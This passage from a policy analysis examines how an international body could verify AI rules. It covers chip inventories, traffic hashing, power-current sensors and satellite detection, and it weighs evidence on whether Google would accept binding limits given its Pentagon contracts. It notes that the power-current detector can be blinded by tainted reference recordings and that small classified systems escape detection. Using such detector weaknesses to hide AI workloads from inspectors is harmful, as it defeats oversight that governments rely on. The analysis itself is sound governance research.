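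The lack of an institution is as much of a problem as the lack of technology. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. She rated full hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now because no central body can demand them, whereas anyone with funding could build a public database of news, patents and chip shipments. Nuclear inspection also developed slowly; the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

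Checking what the chips compute is harder than counting them. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation in 2025 but could do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, so their optimism does not depend on keeping the military out. They describe two methods:

- Some AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which can prove that a certain program ran without revealing its data.
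- New devices in the network could record a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for the network devices. The inspector would hash and time-stamp everything that entered or left a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the record. Harack and colleagues propose checking the secret data inside a neutral data centre guarded by both sides, but they concede that this would have security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

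Sensors have at least worked in a small experiment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one AI chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests. A detector based on these recordings then monitored the chip for other patterns of current. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

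The result is encouraging, but Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than Gemini. The method also depends on honest reference recordings. When he added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of disguised training and gave no warning that it had failed. On a classified network, the military would control what inspectors could record as normal.

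Finding undeclared sites is a separate task. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If dangerous models come to need less computing power, Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to keep control of declared sites but lose the ability to find hidden ones. They deliberately left out legal and sovereignty problems, which would be the main obstacles at a military site.

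### One Gemini model in two places

Suppose Google trains a Gemini model on 100,000 chips in a declared data centre for 90 days, using about 3 × 10^26 operations. It sells the model to businesses and copies it to a classified network with 500 chips. Engineers there spend ten days fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of specialised data. Suppose also that a treaty requires frontier models to pass safety tests and forbids their use in weapons that choose targets without human control.

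| Stage | What an inspector could confirm | What the inspector could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The number of chips, the power they used, and whether the total computation roughly fits the declaration | With today's tools, exactly what program ran and on what data |
| Testing | That one particular set of weights passed the agreed tests, and its hash | That the tests found every dangerous ability |
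| Commercial use | Perhaps that Google is selling the tested model, if proposed methods for rerunning sample requests work | What customers do with the answers |
| Transfer to the classified network | That Google declared a copy with the same hash | That nobody made another copy |
| Fine-tuning on that network | Nothing without the government's permission | Whether anyone changed the model, and how |
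| Military use | Nothing without the government's permission | Whether Gemini chose targets, and whether a person checked them |

The fine-tuning would take about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the number used in the original training run. The classified system would draw half a megawatt, at roughly a kilowatt per chip, which is a twentieth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. It would also fall outside Baker and colleagues' scheme, which covers thousands of chips running for several months. They chose that limit to avoid intruding on smaller projects, but it would exempt much military work.

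Managed access could help a little. The Pentagon might let an inspector calculate the hash of its copy of the model's weights without seeing any requests or answers. A match would prove that those weights were unchanged that day. If engineers had fine-tuned the model, the hashes would differ, but the inspector would not know whether they had taught it military abbreviations or trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Filters outside the model could change without affecting the hash.

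The US National Labs, which have staff with security clearances, could test the altered version instead. That might satisfy Congress, but China would have no reason to trust an American laboratory's report on an American weapon.

Even with full access, inspectors would have no good way to measure from a model's weights whether it is dangerous. Arms inspectors have had better instruments for missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors could tell types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off.

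Inspection is also harder if military and civilian customers use the same model. Civilian and naval reactors can have different designs, so an inspector can examine a power station without learning much about a submarine. But if the Pentagon runs the commercial version of Gemini, a foreign inspector who finds a way to fool it has probably found a weakness in a military system. The US government would then have a reason to keep international inspectors away from Google's commercial model as well.

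This objection is much stronger for tests that need the model's weights than for tests that any customer could run by buying access to Gemini. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Such tools might limit what an examiner sees, but a report that a model has failed a test is itself useful to an enemy. Google could make its commercial model less sensitive by training a separate military one, at some expense.

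### When civilian inspection could coexist with military work

The last two rows of the table support the view that military work makes the IAEA model unworkable. Inspectors would approve a model before the armed forces changed it, and would have no way to enforce the rule on weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. A treaty meant mainly to restrict military use will not achieve that by inspecting Google's data centres.

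The same conclusion follows if small classified systems can produce dangerous new abilities. Frontier training still needs very large sites, but developers keep reducing the computation it requires. Each government would also suspect the other of using the security exclusion to keep its most worrying work from being inspected.

International inspection could coexist with military work, as it has in the United States, where the IAEA has inspected civilian nuclear plants since the 1980s without inspecting weapons. An AI agreement could work similarly if it covered the training and testing of frontier models and kept all large training sites under inspection, whoever used them. This would require a narrower exclusion than the one the United States has for nuclear sites. Governments could exempt classified sites by size instead of purpose, so that a system with 500 chips stayed secret. For a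 system with 50,000, they would have to let inspectors at least count the chips and measure power use, though armies would dislike revealing even that much.

Coexistence is the more convincing conclusion for the kind of cooperation Hassabis has described, because he is mainly concerned with how developers take the last steps to AGI, and Google's present contract does not prevent inspection of that work. A joint project on the CERN model would be even easier to check, since Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to pool resources. Its members could watch the work from inside, but they would face the same problem once one of them took a copy home for its army.

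Neither arrangement would work if the US or Chinese government moved frontier training into a classified programme. Google could offer its training sites to inspectors and keep its military systems physically separate from those sites, but it could not give inspectors access to the Pentagon's network. Under rules like those of INFCIRC/288, it also could not stop the US government from removing its data centres from the list of sites eligible for inspection.

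## How much each act should count as evidence

Nobody has offered Google a treaty that would also bind its rivals, so governments can't observe how it would respond to one. They have to infer its response from what Hassabis and Google have said and done. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s. Most of their methods amount to estimating how likely an insincere actor would have been to do the same thing.

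### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitments

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. Cheap talk can still carry information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender advising a receiver whose decision affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges can be narrower when the two sides want similar things.

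Suppose a company knows how strict AI rules ought to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the government thinks every value equally likely. The government wants the right level, but the company wants rules 0.1 looser. If the government believed any exact figure, the company would understate it. The government can still believe a vaguer message. The company says "strict" if the right level is above 0.7 and "light" if it is below, and the government then chooses the middle of that range, 0.85 or 0.35. When the right level is exactly 0.7, the company wants 0.6, which is equally far from both choices. Above that cutoff it prefers 0.85, and below it 0.35, so it gains nothing by lying. If the company wanted rules 0.25 looser, the cutoff would rise to 1 and the government would learn nothing from the company's message.

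A call for strict rules from a company that would prefer loose ones is therefore mildly informative. But the company in this example cares only about the rules, while a real company may also want to sound responsible to recruits and regulators. That gives it a reason to call for strict rules even if it doesn't want them.

A costly signal is more convincing because an actor without the stated intention would find it too costly to send. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by incurring them immediately, for example by mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public promise that voters would punish the leader for breaking. Fearon called this punishment an audience cost. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but they do better on average by tying their hands, because a leader who keeps the promise avoids the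 punishment.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether keeping the promise avoids it. Combining these differences gives two more kinds, which he called instalment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

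| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | At once | None | Investment in a large testing facility |
| Instalment | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once | Recovers some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret |

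In Quek's experiments, high costs of any kind made a sender more credible, but low costs did so only if they were reducible. Google could take on a reducible cost by designing its data centres for inspection. It would pay extra now, and would save the expense of refitting them only if it later let inspectors in.

Most of this theory came from studying threats, where a state wants its opponent to believe it will fight. Hassabis's proposals require reassurance, because each laboratory would hold back only if it trusted the others to do the same. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) concluded that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 without waiting for the West to do the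 same. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* later tested the model in a laboratory experiment, and the signals moved people's beliefs in the directions Kydd had predicted.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, is less optimistic. A state that intends to fight loses nothing by promising to do so, but disarming to prove good intentions makes even a sincere state more vulnerable. Sincere states may therefore refuse to disarm, which makes them hard to tell from hostile ones. Audience costs are also weaker for promises of restraint, because voters are more likely to punish a leader for conceding too much to an adversary than for breaking a promise to one.

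Even a convincing signal shows only what the sender wants now. A credible commitment is a promise that others expect the sender to keep later. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observed that scholars had often confused the two. The difference matters for AGI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, considered how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identified two obstacles: the gains from breaking a promise may grow until they exceed any penalty, and the people who made the promise may change their minds or lose their positions.

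Google faces both obstacles. It would be most tempted to break a promise to take the last steps to AGI jointly just as AGI came within reach. Hassabis, who has spoken most often about sharing those steps, stepped down as head of the laboratory in August 2026.

### What Google paid for each act

| Act | Cost at the time | Cost of reversing it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for bodies like CERN or the IAEA, from 2023 | Almost none | Almost none | Cheap talk |
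| The Standards Body proposal, July 2026 | Months of preparation and some political goodwill | Embarrassment for Hassabis | A little more than cheap talk |
| The pledge, June 2018 | Some lost military business | Protests from staff and the public | Tied hands |
| Removal of the pledge, February 2025 | Public criticism and a letter from three senators | Google could restore the words in a day, but people would trust them less | An act that loosened an earlier commitment |
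| The classified agreement, April 2026 | Staff protests and resignations, in return for business | Possible retaliation by the Pentagon | A contract whose terms limit Google's control |

The pledge comes closest of these acts to Fearon's idea of tying hands. Google's employees were the audience most able to punish the company for breaking it. The backlash over Maven had made Google wary of any project that would help the US defence industry, according to Fortune (2026). By 2025 staff had less power, and when Google deleted the pledge it got bad publicity but did not visibly lose customers. The pledge had constrained Google less than it seemed to in 2018. That also makes a new promise from Google less credible, at least until someone other than its own staff can enforce it.

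Google did not announce the removal as a change of policy on weapons, so it was hardly trying to send foreign governments a message. The removal is still evidence of Google's preferences, because an act that a company would rather not discuss can reveal more about what it wants than one meant for the public.

The same reasoning applies, in Google's favour, to its withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, which it did not present as an ethical stand. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* concluded that Google "won't build autonomous weapons technology", but Google had left one contest without promising to stay out of others. Had Google said it was leaving on principle, the withdrawal would have been stronger evidence of a commitment, though it might also have hurt Google more, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

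Signing the classified agreement did not set Google apart from most of its rivals, since OpenAI and xAI had already signed similar ones. The terms are more informative. According to Axios, Google's contract was reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, which suggests either that Google cared less about limits or that it negotiated badly. On the day Google signed, the Pentagon announced that it was adding newer Gemini models to its AI portal. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) noted that the Pentagon was also moving to replace Anthropic, which had insisted on limits. Anthropic's refusal put its Pentagon business at risk, so it is credible evidence that the company cared about its limits on military use, but it does not establish that Anthropic would accept an international inspector.

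### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The belief here is that Google would accept binding international limits on its AI if its rivals did. "Willing" means this belief is true, and "unwilling" means it is false. The numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works and are not estimates of Google's intentions.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

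New odds = old odds × (probability of the act if Google is willing ÷ probability of the act if it is unwilling)

Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that the company is willing starts with odds of 1. A willing company would very probably call for an international body, say with a probability of 0.9. An unwilling company might well do so too, say with a probability of 0.6, because the call commits it to little. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives 1.5, and multiplying the starting odds by this gives odds of 1.5, or a 60 per cent chance that the company is willing.

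| Evidence | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | New odds | Chance that Google is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 1.00 | 50% |
| Calls for an international body | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 60% |
| Removal of the pledge | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 39% |
| Classified agreement | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 19% |

On these numbers, the two acts far outweigh the calls. The result also depends on the starting point, so two reasonable people could agree about what each act meant and still disagree about Google. With the same evidence, someone who began at 80 per cent would end at 49 per cent, and someone who began at 20 per cent would end at about 6 per cent.

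### Two corrections

The table counts the contract in full as fresh evidence, which is like counting one decision twice. Its probabilities for the contract should assume that Google has already removed the pledge. A company that has deleted its ban on weapons has largely decided to do more military work, and may then sign whatever agreement comes next. If a willing company would sign at that point with a probability of 0.9 and an unwilling one with 0.95, the contract lowers the figure only from 39 to 38 per cent.

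The contract probably did not follow quite so automatically. Google turned down the drone contest under the same rewritten principles. OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026) records that Google was still pressing for limits on surveillance and weapons less than two weeks before it signed. Google had a decision to make about the terms, so the contract should count as some evidence, but much less than in the table.

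Hassabis's calls for international governance need the same correction. If we counted five interviews as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, they would raise the chance from 50 to 88 per cent. That is absurd, because one conviction or one publicity strategy could have produced all five.

A larger correction follows from the wording of the belief, which concerns what Google would do if its rivals accepted limits. So far they have not. A company might sincerely prefer that everyone hold back and still be afraid to do so alone. Suppose that a willing company values the possible outcomes like this:

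- 4 if it and its rival both hold back
- 3 if it alone does military work
- 2 if both do military work
- 0 if it alone holds back.

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and doing military work is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. The company should hold back only if *p* is above two-thirds. An unwilling company values doing military work alone at 5 instead of 3, so it does the work whatever it expects its rival to do. If both kinds of company think the rival has an even chance of holding back, both sign the contract, and an observer can't tell them apart.

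Game theorists call the willing company's preferences a stag hunt and the unwilling company's a prisoner's dilemma. If a willing company would behave exactly like an unwilling one until its rivals accepted limits, the removal is equally likely from either, and so is the contract. Neither act then changes the 60 per cent figure.

That is probably too generous to Google. The correction works best for weapons, where a laboratory or its government could fall behind a rival. It works less well for surveillance that breaks accepted norms, because Google does not need to help a government spy on its own citizens to keep up with China. Google could also have kept its written pledge and added an exception in case rivals refused to make a similar one. If a willing company had a 0.5 chance of removing the pledge, instead of 0.3, and the contract added no evidence, the figure would be about 52 per cent,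 and Google's acts would roughly cancel out its statements.

How much Google's contracts count as evidence also depends on the kind of limits in question. Yoder points out that observers often cannot tell which issue a state's behaviour is about, and Google's contracts raise the same difficulty. They are considerable evidence about whether Google would accept limits on military use, but weaker evidence about whether it would let inspectors check how it trains the next Gemini, because it could do that and still supply the Pentagon. Hassabis has asked mainly for this second kind of cooperation.

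### Four readings of the record

The harshest reading is that the calls for international governance are insincere, and that Google likes to sound responsible but expects no international body to appear. The best evidence for this reading is that Google removed an existing limit from its AI Principles, then accepted a contract under which it could not veto any lawful use. But critics of the removal, such as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights and Human Rights Watch, were judging the AI Principles and did not discuss Hassabis's proposals.

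In *Costly Concealment* (2022), Yoder and Spaniel argue that a cooperative front can reassure, because a hostile state must make sacrifices to keep one up while it secretly plans something else. This is a reason to hesitate before dismissing friendly words, but it helps Google only a little, because Google did not keep its military business secret and so sacrificed little. A better objection is that Hassabis was interested in international limits before the current race, as his signature on the 2018 autonomous-weapons pledge shows. It would count against this reading if Google publicly backed a particular binding rule that delayed its own models, when it could have defeated the rule by opposing it.

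A second possibility is that Google would accept limits that also bound its rivals, but intends to compete and to arm its own side until such limits exist. Its February 2025 post put "global competition" first among the reasons that led directly to the new principles. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found, over six months, dozens of Chinese procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, but it shows that the Chinese military, like the Pentagon, wants to use its country's leading civilian models, which Google's one-sided pledge did not prevent.

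Hedging fits nearly everything Google has done, but this is weak evidence for it, because a company unwilling to accept limits would behave the same way and give the same reasons. A company that was only hedging should want to be able to stop, yet Google has never published the terms on which it would give up military work or accept inspection. A company that meant such a conditional promise would risk little by making it, because it would owe nothing until its rivals had accepted the same terms. The clearest evidence against hedging would be Google refusing a verifiable agreement that its main competitors had accepted. An earlier warning would be a long military contract with no provision for ending work that a later treaty prohibited.

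The calls and the contracts may also come from people who want different things. Hassabis makes the proposals, which Google has not endorsed, while others decide Google's policy and contracts. On this reading, the calls are sincere but weak evidence of what Google would accept. In the worked example, the probability of hearing them from an unwilling company should then be nearer 0.9 than 0.6, and the calls would hardly raise the figure above 50 per cent.

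This explanation fits poorly with the removal of the pledge. Hassabis co-signed the post that accompanied the removal and later defended the change in an interview. Nothing he has said in public suggests that he disliked the decision, though he may have defended it out of loyalty. The explanation would be weaker still if internal records showed that he had argued for removing the pledge, or if Pichai made support for an international body company policy and committed Google to its rules. Google has already moved slightly towards Hassabis's position on testing by joining the talks on a private standards body, though not on anything international.

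Hassabis and Google may see no contradiction. They may think democracies should first lead in AI and defend themselves, then use that lead to create rules for everyone. The 2025 post's case for democratic leadership supports this reading, as does the July 2026 essay, in which Hassabis called for policy that "fosters international collaboration on key safety issues" and hoped that everyone would have access to AI's benefits. On this reading, military contracts with the United States would be part of the first stage.

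The hard part is getting from the first stage to the second. Patell and Guest's work suggests that promises of restraint become harder to believe as the country making them grows more powerful relative to others. China would have to trust a coalition that had spent years building a military lead to then share control, and Hassabis has not said when or how China would join. CSET warned that by presenting its AI as democratic, the US government may alienate partners who do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. Google's AI Principles add to that risk because they do not limit its military work to democracies. This reading would lose support if the coalition had working tests and still offered China no terms for joining, or if Google sold military AI to an authoritarian government.

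The explanations based on hedging and on the plan for a coalition could both be true, and together they account for the military work better than insincerity alone does. Neither explains why Google gave up its promise on surveillance or why it accepted weaker terms than OpenAI reportedly did. A commercial motive explains both decisions quite well, and Hassabis could still sincerely want international rules.

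### How China and others have read the changes

Little is on record about how Chinese officials, scholars or media interpreted the Pentagon contracts or the removal of the pledge, and no Chinese government statement about either is readily available. Researchers abroad may have missed Chinese-language commentary, so the lack of known reactions should not count as evidence of indifference. The better-known Chinese statements are about a US-led body for AI, not Google's military work.

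However, Google had made its promise directly to Chinese readers when Pichai (2018), in *Google 的AI*, published the AI Principles on the company's Chinese blog on 8 June 2018. An undated copy of *AI Responsibility*, a page on Google's developer site for China, still has the older wording, in English and Chinese, about applications Google will not pursue. The page may be out of date, but a Chinese official who compared it with the current principles could reasonably ask which applied.

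The nearest evidence about Chinese views concerns AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the world's best players of the board game Go, including the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen in 2017. That year, Lawfare, a US publication on security and law, discussed the Chinese military's interest in the program. Patell and Guest quote Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's abilities and American state power, treating the private company's abilities as an extension of the US government's.

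If Chinese military planners still think this way, they may never have given the pledge much weight, and they would have learned little from its removal. This inference rests on how they discussed a game-playing program years before Google supplied Gemini to the Pentagon. The contracts could equally have convinced them of something they had only suspected. Either way, Hassabis would find it harder to present himself in Beijing as an independent scientist.

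Gemini's many uses make the problem worse. Hickey, an OpenAI employee, argues in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that general-purpose models make it hard for one state to judge another's intentions, because adapting a civilian model for military use costs so little. A foreign government that saw Google train a larger Gemini would not know whether to expect a better search engine or a better targeting system. The 2018 pledge gave foreign governments one small reason to expect the search engine.

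Outside China, published reactions came mostly from campaigners and journalists, not governments. An AFP report on the removal, published by Turkey's Daily Sabah as *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025), quoted no reaction from China or any other foreign government. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covered the Pentagon negotiations in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The entry stated that no harm had yet occurred. It was partly AI-generated and carried a notice that it did not represent the official views of the organisation or its member countries.
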